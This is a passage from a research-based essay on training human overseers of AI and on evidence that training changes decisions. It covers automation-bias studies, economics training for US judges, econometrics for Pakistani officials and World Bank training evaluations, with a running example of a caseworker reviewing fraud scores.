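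Few studies of people working with AI give participants feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, included ten studies that told participants how well they were doing during the main task. Nearly all of these involved classification or prediction, such as judging whether a defendant would reoffend. Only one asked people to produce something (translated computer code).

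A more targeted method is to find where a system fails and teach people to recognise those cases. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested this by describing groups of cases in plain language and teaching them to users before the task. On images of road traffic, people and the AI each scored about 79 per cent alone, and people who used the AI without the lesson scored 77.2 per cent. The lesson raised accuracy by 5.4 per cent, so people using the AI did better than either alone. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, where the AI was about 20 points better than the participants, the lesson made no difference.

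A person who can do the task unaided can use a hint about where the AI goes wrong, because they can fall back on their own answer. Someone who could not have answered the question themselves learns only that the AI may be wrong. As models overtake people at more tasks, more overseers will be in this position.

Learners also have to recognise a weak spot when they meet it. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) measured whether people could predict when a language model would fail. Teaching improved their predictions in ten subjects and worsened them in four. Matching a new question to a general description of a failure was difficult. Ana could learn that the fraud score is unreliable for shared houses and still fail to recognise one because the claimants list their room numbers in different ways.

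### Planted errors and the risk of general distrust

Trainers were exposing people to machine failures long before chatbots. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* reports a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the alarm missed, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

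Those who had experienced the misses monitored the process more carefully and overlooked fewer faults when no alarm sounded. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more than the others did and were just as likely to follow a wrong one. Because practice with one kind of failure did not prepare them for another, an office that wants Ana to catch both wrong scores and missing documents should plant both in her practice files.

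*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of older research, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That may be right if "prevent" means eliminate, but it is too sweeping if it means that training cannot reduce errors, since experience of misses reduced one kind of error in the process-control experiment.

Practice with failures can also lower trust indiscriminately. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool that got 10, 30 or 50 per cent of its diagrams wrong. People who saw more errors used the tool less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although failing an easy task might seem more alarming. A trainer who plants errors therefore also has to explain them.

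Another reason for caution is that errors were much more common in these experiments than they usually are at work. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the Estonian experiment, as were half of those given to the Lahore doctors who received flawed advice. The US health research agency AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when errors are rare. Training that helps people catch errors in a test full of them may therefore help much less after six months at work.

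### Changing the screen or the order of work

An employer can also try to improve oversight by changing what reviewers see on screen. Unlike a lesson, the change appears at every decision, so reviewers don't have to remember it. But it can also make them trust wrong outputs.

Explaining an AI system's suggestions does not necessarily help people catch its errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI system. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions that came with written reasons, while highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that earlier studies found explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance. A well-written reason for a wrong answer is still persuasive, and a reviewer has to know the subject to find the flaw.

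A more detailed display can increase the number of good decisions without making people better at recognising bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, compared four displays. The simplest gave only the AI's overall advice. The others added explanations, separate advice based on each type of input, or both. The share of trials on which people rightly accepted or rightly overrode the AI rose from 61.8 per cent with the simplest display to 66.9 per cent with the fullest, because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. The AI was right on 75 per cent of trials, so someone who always accepted its advice would have done better than the average participant with any of the displays.

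Some displays help people more than others in telling good advice from bad. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in right and wrong answers alike, while links to sources, which readers can check, made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", can also reduce reliance on wrong answers, though the effect depends on the wording.

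Older research on automation is more favourable to transparency. According to slides from the National Academies, a review of 15 studies found that displays showing how the automation was working reduced the harm from its failures in 12 studies and increased it in none. An operator who can see what a machine is doing can check that against the rest of the plant, while a chatbot's defence of its own answer gives the user less to check. The slides also mention telling people, before they start using the automation, how it works and how it could fail, so training and transparency overlap in this research.

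Changing the order of work is easier than redesigning a system. Researchers at Columbia University found that people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. One of them reports in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that even physicians did this, especially when they read the AI's explanation first. Ana's office could therefore hide the fraud score until she has read the claim and recorded a provisional decision. If she then changes her mind, the office has a record of how the score affected her judgment. However, she would have to read every file properly, and twelve minutes may not be enough.

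None of these experiments directly compares a course with a new screen. A fair comparison would randomly assign reviewers to get the course, the new screen, both or neither. The two together could help more than their separate effects added up, because a link to a source helps only someone who opens it and understands it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends a combination of this kind. It says clinicians should assess the patient first, then look for contradictions with the AI's advice, and should train on simulations in which the advice is deliberately wrong. That programme is sensible on present evidence, but the review does not test it.

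### Errors that leave no trace in the output

Nearly all of these experiments gave people an output and enough information to judge it. The Lahore doctors had the whole case and could work out the diagnosis themselves. Overseers often have less information, and they can't detect some errors from what is on the screen, however well they read it.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice from an AI, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI produced no output to prompt them. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) also treats incorrect advice and missing advice as separate problems.

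Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a tumour, and flags 60 for a radiologist, including 15 of the 20. Even if training made the radiologist perfect at reading flagged scans, the other five tumours would be missed because nobody opens the 940 unflagged scans. In the process-control experiment, practice with missed alarms worked because participants could check the process themselves. The hospital would have to give the radiologist a similar opportunity, for example by adding a random selection of unflagged scans to the queue.

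Other errors produce output that looks normal. The intelligence analysts learned to look for flaws such as waxy skin and garbled lettering. If a newer image generator no longer makes those mistakes, that training doesn't help, and they have to ask where the picture came from instead. Similarly, a chatbot's summary of a long file can be accurate in every sentence but omit the one document that would change the decision.

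The same can happen to Ana when the mistake is in the data. Suppose a database has merged the records of two claimants with the same name, one of whom has a second job. The software gives the other claimant a fraud score of 88. Ana opens the file, which draws on the same database, and finds the second job listed. The score fits the file, the explanation on her screen is coherent, and a colleague who reviewed the case independently would agree with her. She could find the mistake by calling the claimant or the supposed employer, but nothing in front of her gives her a reason to.

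## Whether training changes the decisions of judges and officials

Researchers have tracked the decisions that some judges and officials made at work after training. Most were trained in economics, statistics or finance rather than AI. This evidence is still relevant because trials of AI training have mostly measured test performance, often within minutes of the lesson. The two most intensive courses probably changed real decisions, including court rulings and budget requests. One-day courses had a small effect or none that researchers could detect.

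### Econometrics for new officials in Pakistan

Econometrics uses statistics to answer economic questions, such as whether a policy caused a change or merely coincided with it. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) tested whether learning econometrics changes the policies officials choose. The participants were about 200 new entrants to Pakistan's elite civil service, which selects roughly that many from 15,000 candidates a year. They were still at the training academy, although the researchers call them deputy ministers and the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* calls them senior.

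In October 2020 each official chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to econometrics, and *Mindsight*, a self-help book that served as a placebo. A lottery then decided which book they got. Officials who chose the econometrics book had a 60 per cent chance of getting it, and those who chose the self-help book had a 15 per cent chance of getting the econometrics book. The researchers compared officials who had made the same choice, so an existing interest in statistics could not explain the results.

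Besides reading their book, the officials had to write a 1,500-word summary of it and another 1,500 words on how they would apply it in their jobs. In March 2021 they watched a lecture by one of the book's authors, heard the best essay writers present their work and discussed what they had learned. The workshop counted for 5 per cent of the academy's graduation requirements, and academy results influence an official's first postings. The top essays also won vouchers worth up to $150.

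About six months after the training, the econometrics group scored 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy in the academy's regular assessments, which the researchers had not requested. A gain of 0.8 would lift an average official above about 79 per cent of the comparison group. Scores for teamwork, which the book does not cover, did not change.

The researchers also asked officials what they would pay for three kinds of information about deworming schoolchildren: the results of a randomised trial, a simple comparison of schools with and without deworming, and the advice of a senior bureaucrat. Compared with the placebo group, trained officials offered about four times as much public money for the trial results, about a third less for the simple comparison, and about the same for the advice. The training had therefore increased demand for the trial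 results in particular, rather than for information in general. But officials were only stating amounts, which is easier than finding the money in a real budget.

The officials then had to choose between deworming and computer labs for the schools of Kuchlak, a small town in Balochistan. After choosing, they read that a long-running trial had found that deworming raised hourly earnings by 13 per cent up to 20 years later, and chose again. Among trained officials, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The change came from those who had expected an effect smaller than 13 per cent. On average, the placebo group hardly changed its beliefs.

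This choice was part of an experiment. Officials of similar rank did face such a decision at the time, but no child in Kuchlak got a tablet or a computer because of these answers. Participants may also try to give the answer they think the researchers want. To counter this, Mehmood and colleagues told everyone beforehand that the research team recommended the computer labs.

A more serious limitation is that the test closely matched the course. The book teaches that randomised trials are the best evidence, and the officials then saw one trial, which supported deworming. They saw no evidence about the other option, computer labs, and researchers have long disagreed about how much mass deworming helps. An official who had learned to weigh evidence and one who had learned to trust anything called a randomised trial would both have switched to deworming.

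### What the officials did a year later

A later version of the study, presented in the conference slides *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023), reports evidence from the officials' own work. One year on, trained officials were twice as likely as the others to recommend funding for the policy backed by a trial, and they recommended three times as much money. Training made no difference to their requests for school and orphanage renovations, for which they had seen no trial evidence.

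These official budget requests could damage an official's reputation, so they are much stronger evidence than answers in an experiment, though the finance ministry could refuse them. The policy was again deworming, and the researchers themselves had shown everyone the trial results. The finding therefore concerns how long the officials acted on one piece of evidence, not whether they looked for evidence on other policies without prompting.

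Another weakness is that the trial was registered late. Researchers register a trial in advance to show that they did not choose their outcomes after seeing the results. The registration, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), dates from December 2022, but Mehmood (2022) had already reported the one-year results in an abstract for a conference that June.

A second experiment could show whether the training improves judgment or merely creates a preference for trials. The researchers randomly assigned 230 Pakistani tax officers to econometrics training or a comparison group. They also gave each officer one of two handouts reporting that reminder letters increase tax payments. One described a randomised trial, and the other described a study that had found only a correlation. If the training teaches people to distinguish strong evidence from weak, trained officers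 should send more reminders after reading about the trial, but not after reading about the correlation. The researchers also planned to measure how much tax each officer's district collected. In January 2023 they had the data but had not analysed them. Mehmood (2024) says in a research summary that the work now extends to front-line officials, but gives no results for them.

### An economics course for American judges

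The longest record of decisions made after a training course comes from the United States. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne started the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week course held at a beachside hotel. The organisers paid all expenses and invited the judges' families. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, and the topics included supply and demand, property rights, regulation and basic statistics. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

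*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) linked the attendance records to about 200,000 published decisions of the federal appeals courts and about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. It compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues who attended at other times. Suppose one judge attended in 1980 and another on the same court in 1984. If the first judge's votes changed between 1979 and 1981 and the second's did not, the course is a possible reason. Most federal courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the two should have heard similar cases. The main analysis leaves out judges who never attended, because their decisions were already following a different trend before their colleagues took the course.

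| Outcome | Change after the course | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals court opinions | Up by about 0.3 standard deviations | Faded in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up by 16 to 17 percentage points | Votes may have been shifting already |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up by 30 points within six years | Small sample, and other estimates are as low as 5 points |
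| Conservative votes in other cases | No clear change | Small sample |
| Votes in antitrust cases | No clear change | Only about 100 cases |
| Prison sentences in trial courts | Up by about 6 points | Judges may have chosen when to attend |

The researchers measured economic language with software that scores how close an opinion's vocabulary is to terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". A higher score does not prove that a judge reasoned differently, because clerks help write opinions and a judge can add economic terms to a decision already made. The votes matter more, and an extra 16 votes against the agency in every 100 such cases is a large change in a court whose decisions the Supreme Court rarely reviews.

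### Would the judges have changed anyway?

Judges chose whether to apply, so some might have signed up because they were already becoming more sceptical of regulation. A change that began before the course would then be wrongly attributed to it.

Ash and colleagues have several reasons to think this explains little. The organisers invited all federal judges and admitted applicants in the order they applied. From 1977 to the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so some judges had to wait for a later session. Among judges who attended at some point, older judges tended to go earlier, but the party of the president who appointed them did not predict the year they went. The results for language and for votes against agencies also hold when the researchers include only the years when the course was full.

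Still, the timing of attendance was not fully random. The waiting list may have delayed a judge by a session or two, but the judge had decided when to apply. This matters for the votes against agencies because, in most versions of the analysis, judges had already begun to vote against agencies more often in the three years before they attended. This earlier trend disappears when the researchers account for how many of a judge's colleagues had taken the course, or for each judge's own long-term trend, and the effect of the course remains. But they acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that judges enrolled as their views were shifting.

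The evidence on sentencing has a different gap, because the records start in 1992, when the course was no longer oversubscribed. Judges whose sentences the researchers could observe both before and after the course therefore probably attended when they wished. Their sentencing showed no sign of changing before they attended, which is reassuring, but the waiting list cannot be used to support the sentencing result.

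Some of the findings also depend on how the researchers weight cases. Their main analysis gives each judge equal weight in each year. When they give every case equal weight instead, so that busy courts and later years count for more, the effects on language and on votes against agencies no longer hold, but the effect on prison sentences remains.

The course probably did change how judges wrote and voted in its early years, but the size of the effect, 16 points, is less certain than its direction. The study also cannot separate the effect of the two weeks in the classroom from the effects of what attendance led to. The organisers kept sending judges material and inviting them to events, and some judges went on to advanced courses. Attendees appointed by Republican presidents also became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' network.

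### What a single day can do

American states have public utility commissions that decide how much electricity and gas companies may charge. They are supposed to let a company's shareholders earn about what they would get from a business with similar risks. A standard formula in finance, the capital asset pricing model, estimates that return:

expected return = safe rate + β × (market return − safe rate)

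The safe rate is what government bonds pay, and β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market. If bonds pay 3 per cent, the market is expected to return 8 per cent and a utility has a β of 0.5, its shareholders should expect 3 + 0.5 × (8 − 3), or 5.5 per cent.

Azgad-Tromer and Talley (2017), in *The Utility of Finance*, examined nearly a thousand such decisions in the United States and Canada between 2005 and 2016. The permitted returns clustered around round numbers, especially 10 per cent, regardless of interest rates, and were usually far higher than the formula implies. Some commissioners and their staff attended a one-day course on the formula. Their later decisions moved closer to it, but Azgad-Tromer and Talley call the effect relatively modest and suggest one day may have been too short.

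Lack of knowledge was only one possible reason for the high returns. Commissions made up entirely of elected members allowed returns more than a percentage point lower than fully appointed ones, presumably because voters pay the bills. A commission may also deliberately allow a high return so that the company can afford spare capacity and avoid blackouts, which means a decision closer to the formula is not necessarily better. A finance course can correct a mistake, but it is less likely to change the decisions of a regulator with other priorities.

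A larger study, *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden and colleagues, 2020), tested a one-day course about implicit bias, the unconscious associations that can influence how people treat others. The New York Police Department began sending its officers on the course in 2018, and the researchers arranged for groups of officers to take it in random order. Officers understood implicit bias better afterwards, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the course reduced racial and ethnic disparities in what officers did on the street, such as whom they stopped and arrested. The course may have had an effect too small to detect, because many other things influence an arrest.

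This result is discouraging for AI training because the bias course resembles the lessons on automation bias that many overseers receive. Both explain a mental tendency and ask people to resist it while they work quickly. Police training can do more when it teaches a skill. *Can Institutions Be Reformed from Within?* (Banerjee et al., 2012) tested five reforms across 162 police stations in Rajasthan, India. Training in investigation and in dealing with the public was one of only two with robust results, and it made crime victims more satisfied. But victims' satisfaction is easier to improve than racial disparities, so the comparison with New York is loose.

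Large gains in test scores do not necessarily mean that decisions will change. In *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026), researchers randomly assigned public officials in Latin America and the Caribbean to take a seven-question test either before or after a short online course on behavioural economics. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. The econometrics group in Pakistan made a similar gain in research methods, but the Latin American trial did not measure what officials decided and left the effect on policy to further research.

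### What the effective courses had in common

| Course | Length | Main idea | Effect on later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics for US judges | Two weeks | Weigh costs against benefits | Probably large |
| Econometrics in Pakistan | Two essays and a seminar over four months | A trial is better evidence than a correlation | Large, but shown for one policy |
| Finance for utility regulators | One day | Returns should reflect risk | Modest |
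| Implicit bias for New York police | One day | Unconscious associations affect behaviour | None detected |
| Introductory AI course | Often a few hours | Several at once | Largely unmeasured |

The longer courses had larger effects, but the four courses also differed in their subjects, participants and research methods. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so the true effects of training are probably smaller than the published ones.

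High stakes may help, but they don't seem essential. The Pakistani officials had good reason to work hard because their grades affected their careers. The American judges had jobs for life and came for other reasons. The hotel may have been one of them, but many judges wrote afterwards that the classes were demanding. Both groups spent long enough on the material to practise using it.

Both courses also taught a simple idea that applies to almost any case, so judges and officials don't have to remember a list of warnings. A judge can ask what any rule costs and whom it benefits, and an official can check any claim about a policy by asking whether the people who got the policy were comparable to those who did not.

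Finally, the participants had discretion, meaning they could decide either way without breaking a rule. The course affected judges' votes in regulatory disputes, where the law is often unclear. Paul Michel, an appeals court judge, wrote that it gave him "a principled basis for deciding close cases". Discretion is not enough by itself, since police officers also have a good deal of it. But where a rule dictates the answer, no course can change the decision.

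A typical short AI course differs on most of these points. Ana could finish one without a question to ask about her next file. Her equivalent of the judges' question about costs might be, "What innocent reason could make this claim resemble a fraudulent one?" She could practise asking it on thirty old files and write a page on the three that surprised her. That would take a day or two, far less time than the judges spent.

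Practice with a specific AI tool also makes a difference. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial with 1,559 Pakistani trial judges. One group got JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani laws and rulings, and six 90-minute lectures and assignments on using it in their work. A second group got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The third took only the general course.

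The judges with specific training used JudgeGPT four times as much as those who took the general course. They asked it more often to improve or summarise a text, where a judge can compare the answer with the original, and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, where invented rulings are a greater risk. Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases. A district with a typical share of them resolved 6.3 per cent more, and appeals fell slightly.

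This supports training people on the system they actually use, but the evidence is about productivity. The researchers did not plant errors in JudgeGPT's answers to see who noticed them. A low appeal rate is only an indirect check, because a party must spot a mistake and be able to afford to challenge it. The choice of safer tasks is the finding closest to oversight, since a judge who avoids asking the system questions it tends to get wrong has fewer errors to catch.

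These results apply better to some overseers than to others. A manager who is considering a fraud detector is in much the same position as the Pakistani officials. The supplier offers a correlation, such as lower losses in cities that bought the software, and the manager can demand a trial on the office's own claims before signing. Judges and legislators also make a limited number of decisions, with time to think and a duty to give reasons. Ana decides forty cases a day, and in each she has to spot any error in a particular output. None of the studies of training in economics, econometrics or finance tested a task like hers.

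### Better judgment or the teachers' outlook

The judges who took the economics course mostly shifted in one direction, ruling against regulators more often and sending more people to prison. Businesses and conservative foundations had paid for the course, and Manne belonged to the early law-and-economics movement, which was known for criticising labour and environmental regulation. The change could reflect better reasoning or ideological influence.

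In 1993 the appeals court judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken the course, considered a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency to make local companies pay for a new water supply after groundwater pollution. He rejected the plan as arbitrary and criticised the agency's spending as unrestrained. An admirer of the course could conclude that Jolly had learned to ask whether a measure was worth its cost, while a critic could conclude that he had learned to count the companies' costs more carefully than the residents' risks. It is hard to tell from one ruling which of them is right, and the ruling cannot show what Jolly would have decided without the course.

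Those who favour the first reading can point out that the course taught mainstream economics, and that judges appointed by both parties, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, praised it. Before the course, judges who had never considered the costs of regulation might well have been upholding too many rules. Ash and colleagues also cite Baye and Wright, who found that litigants were less likely to appeal against the antitrust decisions of judges with economics training. That could mean the decisions were better, or that the losing side expected little sympathy from an appeals court where many judges had taken the same course.

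Other evidence fits the second reading. Judges adopted the concepts of economics but used no more statistical language than before, and perhaps less. Later judges did not cite their opinions more often. George Priest, who taught on the course, recalled that its liberal economists had to lecture on topics far from their own expertise. The sentencing results are also hard to explain by reasoning alone, because the curriculum did not emphasise criminal law and economic theory can support either longer sentences, which deter crime, or shorter ones, because prison is expensive. Friedman used to open his lectures with the case for legalising drugs, and the increase in prison sentences for drug crimes was only about 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance, compared with about 8 points for other crimes.

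The two readings are compatible, because a teacher can influence honest and intelligent people without telling them anything false. Ash and colleagues explain this with a model of persuasion by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Suppose a judge reviews 100 regulations, believes that 30 are wasteful without knowing which, and strikes one down only if it is more likely than not to be wasteful. With no further information, the judge upholds all 100. A sponsor who dislikes regulation then pays for an economic test that flags all 30 wasteful regulations but also 29 of the 70 sound ones. The judge knows how the test works. Just over half of the 59 flagged regulations are wasteful, so the judge strikes down all 59.

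Before the test, the judge made 30 mistakes by upholding wasteful rules. Afterwards, the judge made 29 by striking down sound ones. The judge's accuracy barely improved, but the sponsor went from no victories to 59. A rise in votes against agencies may likewise mean that judges have become more willing to strike down rules, rather than better at telling wasteful rules from sound ones.

AI courses can influence officials' decisions. Mehmood summarises an experiment in which he, Naseer and Chen randomly assigned senior Pakistani bureaucrats to workshops on AI. The workshops affected how willing the officials were to adopt AI and how much money they allocated to digital projects. Sessions on AI fairness, also randomly assigned, reduced both. Citizens rated the officials' efforts higher after the AI workshops, particularly in land disputes, and lower after the fairness sessions.

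Without knowing which projects were good, we can't tell whether fairness training made officials worse at their jobs. Some of the projects may have deserved less money, and citizens' ratings might not reveal harm to a minority. Still, the experiment makes it harder to regard any AI course as neutral, whether a technology company or a foundation worried about AI's dangers pays for it.

An office that trains the managers who buy its AI systems can check whether the course improved their judgment by testing them before and after it on past purchases whose outcomes are known. If the managers approve more of both the good and the bad purchases afterwards, or fewer of both, they have probably picked up the teacher's attitude rather than learned to tell good purchases from bad ones.

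## Why learning often fails to change an organisation

The American judges and Pakistani officials could act on what they had learned because they controlled their own votes and budget requests. Most people who take a course need something from others, such as a manager's permission or working software, before they can use what they learned. In 2008 World Bank evaluators concluded that most of the Bank's courses taught participants something, but that only about half substantially changed how people worked or what their institutions could do. A trial in Ghana's civil service and studies of hospital teams help explain why, and are also relevant to a dispute about whether an organisation should train its staff before or after it changes their roles and incentives.

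### The learner, the course and the workplace

Transfer of training has two parts. People have to apply what they learned to cases that differ from those on the course, and they have to keep applying it over time. Most research on the subject builds on a model that Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford published in 1988. Grossman and Salas (2011), in *The transfer of training*, organise their review around its three inputs:

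- *The learner*, including ability, confidence, motivation and the belief that the training is useful.
- *The design of the course*, including realistic practice, examples of good and bad performance, and the chance to make mistakes.
- *The work environment*, including support from managers and colleagues, opportunities to use the skill, and follow-up.

Each input affects how much people learn and remember, and so how much they can apply. It can also directly affect whether they apply it. For example, Ana could remember everything she learned about shared addresses and still stop reporting them because her manager never replies.

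*Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010) pooled 89 studies of what predicts transfer. Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.37. The correlation was 0.27 for transfer climate (the cues and consequences at work that encourage or discourage the use of a skill), 0.23 for motivation and 0.21 for support from managers and colleagues. An earlier meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 for cognitive ability, but even at that level cognitive ability explains less than a fifth of the variation in transfer.

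These correlations do not show that the workplace matters less than the learner, because they compare people with one another and so largely miss obstacles that everyone shares. If the software returns every cleared claim to the queue, it hinders the most and least able caseworkers alike, so it explains none of the difference between them. An employer can also fix the software more easily than it can raise its employees' intelligence.

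However, some of the workplace figures may be too high. Blume and colleagues found stronger relationships when the same people rated both their workplace and their own use of the training at the same time. Someone who enjoyed a course may give generous answers to both questions. The figures for cognitive ability are less prone to this problem because researchers usually measure it with a test.

Most of the predictors were more closely related to transfer for open skills, which require judgment, than for closed skills, which follow a fixed procedure. Ana's motivation and her manager's attitude therefore probably matter more for deciding whether a fraud score is wrong, which is an open skill, than for stopping an AI system with a button, which is a closed one.

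Course design also matters. In error management training, people make mistakes during practice and learn from them. Nina Keith and Michael Frese pooled 24 studies of it in 2008 and found an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations on tasks like those in the training and 0.8 on tasks that required people to adapt. This supports giving Ana practice files with varied errors, although most of the studies tested people soon after training rather than months later at work. A 2005 meta-analysis by Paul Taylor and colleagues covered training in which people watch a behaviour and then practise it. Transfer was greatest when the course showed both good and bad examples, when the trainees' managers also took it, and when the workplace introduced rewards and sanctions to encourage use of the skill.

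Taylor and colleagues also found larger effects on learning than on behaviour at work, and the smallest effects on organisational results. It is harder to say how much of the effect is lost between learning and results. Trainers often repeat a 1982 estimate that only 10 per cent of spending on training leads to any change at work. Grossman and Salas cite it too, but its author measured nothing and offered the number as a rhetorical flourish.

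### The World Bank evaluates its own training

The World Bank was spending about $720 million a year on training teachers, health workers, farmers and officials in developing countries. More than 90 per cent of the money went through investment projects, which might build a school and train its teachers. The rest went through the World Bank Institute, the Bank's training arm. The World Bank's *Capacity Building in Africa* (2005) had concluded that training and technical assistance often failed to build lasting capacity in the public sector. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group then examined training separately.

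The World Bank's *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008) surveyed 548 former participants in six countries and studied 37 training programmes in Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Tunisia. It tried to trace each programme's effects from learning to behaviour at work and then to the institution's capacity, much as Kirkpatrick's levels suggest.

The evaluators found good learning in most of the programmes they could rate, but the evidence was weaker than that suggests. Few programmes had tested participants, so the evaluators relied partly on interviews and sometimes inferred learning from changes at work. The World Bank Institute had tested participants before and after 45 of its courses. Average scores rose only from 42.6 to 53.0 per cent, and 22 per cent of the courses showed no statistically significant gain.

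Results at work were more mixed. Sixty per cent of survey respondents who attended project training, and 50 per cent of those who attended the institute's courses, reported substantial improvements in key parts of their work. Many of the others reported small changes, but fewer than one in six could give examples when interviewers asked. The evaluators could judge the effect on institutional capacity in only 21 of the 37 programmes, and they rated it good in 11 of those.

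The survey asked people who had seen less than a substantial effect, about 45 per cent of respondents, for the main reason. They gave three explanations. Some participants did not know how to apply what they had learned, some lacked the incentives or resources to do so, and some had attended a course that did not match their organisation's needs.

| Reason | Project training | World Bank Institute training |
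|---|---|---|
| The new knowledge had little relevance to important parts of the job | 44% | 57% |
| The participant lacked resources or support | 13% | 17% |
| The participant did not know how to apply the content | 11% | 5% |
| The participant learned little that was new | 7% | 9% |

By this measure, poor targeting was the main problem and failure to learn was a minor one. One trainee in Bangladesh told the evaluators that about 30 per cent of the class needed the training for their work, another 30 per cent had come to represent their ministries, and 40 per cent were there to "fill seats".

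Poor design also contributed. The institute's median course lasted three days, and about half of all participants said their course had not spent significant time on practical exercises. Of the programmes whose follow-up support the evaluators could rate, 14 of the 26 in projects provided enough, but only 2 of the institute's 6 did.

### Burkina Faso and Bangladesh

A sound course can come too early. In Burkina Faso, a project trained government personnel managers to evaluate their staff's performance long before the government decided to introduce performance-based evaluation. More practice or a better lecturer would not have helped, because their employer did not yet use the technique they had learned.

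In another project in Burkina Faso, the government replaced the second year of teachers' two-year initial preparation with courses for teachers already in post. The courses matched teachers' needs poorly, and few teachers attended, partly because they lacked the means and incentives. By the project's midpoint, teaching quality had fallen.

Bangladesh's central bank had a much better result. Its partnership with the World Bank Institute created a policy analysis unit that produced high-quality research, and this was the only one of the institute's programmes in which the evaluators could establish that capacity had improved. The bank's governor strongly supported the unit, and a related World Bank project helped pay for technical assistance, equipment and higher salaries. The programme therefore had nearly everything that the failed ones lacked, which makes it impossible to know how much the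 training contributed.

Two training programmes in one Bangladeshi export project had different results. Tariff officials attended a largely theoretical course on trade policy. Their agency's leaders changed often and had little commitment to reform, and staff did not know how long they would keep their posts. The evaluators rated the outcome poor. Revenue officials learned to use new customs software through practical exercises, and consultants stayed for two years to help them. The evaluators rated that outcome good, but acknowledged that software is also easier to teach than policy analysis, so support was not the only difference. An AI office should likewise expect that teaching reviewers to use software will be easier than teaching them to question a supplier's claims.

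### What survives the Bank's objections

The Bank's management accepted many of the recommendations but disputed the evidence. Only 23 per cent of the people the evaluators tried to survey had responded, and only 11 per cent in Mexico. The judgment about institutional capacity rested on 21 programmes. Management also argued that some events aim to inform officials about policy options, and that it is unrealistic to expect every such event to produce a measurable change at work.

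The criticism of the numbers is right. About 55 per cent of respondents reported a substantial effect, but the true share would be 13 per cent if no non-respondents had benefited and 90 per cent if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot show where the true share lies between them. Even if the 21 programmes had been a random sample, 11 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 32 to 72 per cent. "About half" is therefore a rough description, and without a comparison group it does not estimate the effect of training.

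The evaluators replied that several sources pointed the same way. In the World Bank Institute's own surveys, for example, 55 per cent of participants rated their use of what they had learned at 5 or higher on a 7-point scale. But these were also self-reports, and a 5 does not necessarily mean a substantial change. The Bank's board committee acknowledged the weaknesses but still found the conclusions consistent with its members' experience. Some members thought that success half the time was rather good. *Training for nothing?*, from the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the Bank, quoted a campaigner who took the same figure as proof that the Bank was "really failing to deliver". Neither reading has much support without a benchmark.

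The comparison between projects and the institute is also doubtful, because project training came with buildings, equipment and a multi-year agreement, and the institute's courses often came with none of these. As management pointed out, it is therefore unfair to attribute the gap between them to the quality of the teaching. The gap does fit the view that the surroundings affect the results of training.

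The individual cases are the strongest part of the evaluation, because they show why each failure happened and do not depend on the response rate. For example, a personnel manager in Burkina Faso could not use a technique before the government adopted it. The order of the three explanations is less certain. Participants most often blamed irrelevant content, but the evaluators' analysis of the survey answers found that support from managers and colleagues was most strongly associated with success. The categories also overlap. The personnel managers might well have told an interviewer that performance evaluation was irrelevant to their jobs, when they lacked a policy that made it relevant.

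In reply to management's other objection, the evaluators said they had counted learning about policy options as a success if it informed any decision at work. That is a fair standard for training people who oversee AI. A course for the people who review fraud scores has failed if they review them as before, although a talk that tells all staff what the score is can be worthwhile without changing anyone's routine.

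### Ghana's trial of individual and team training

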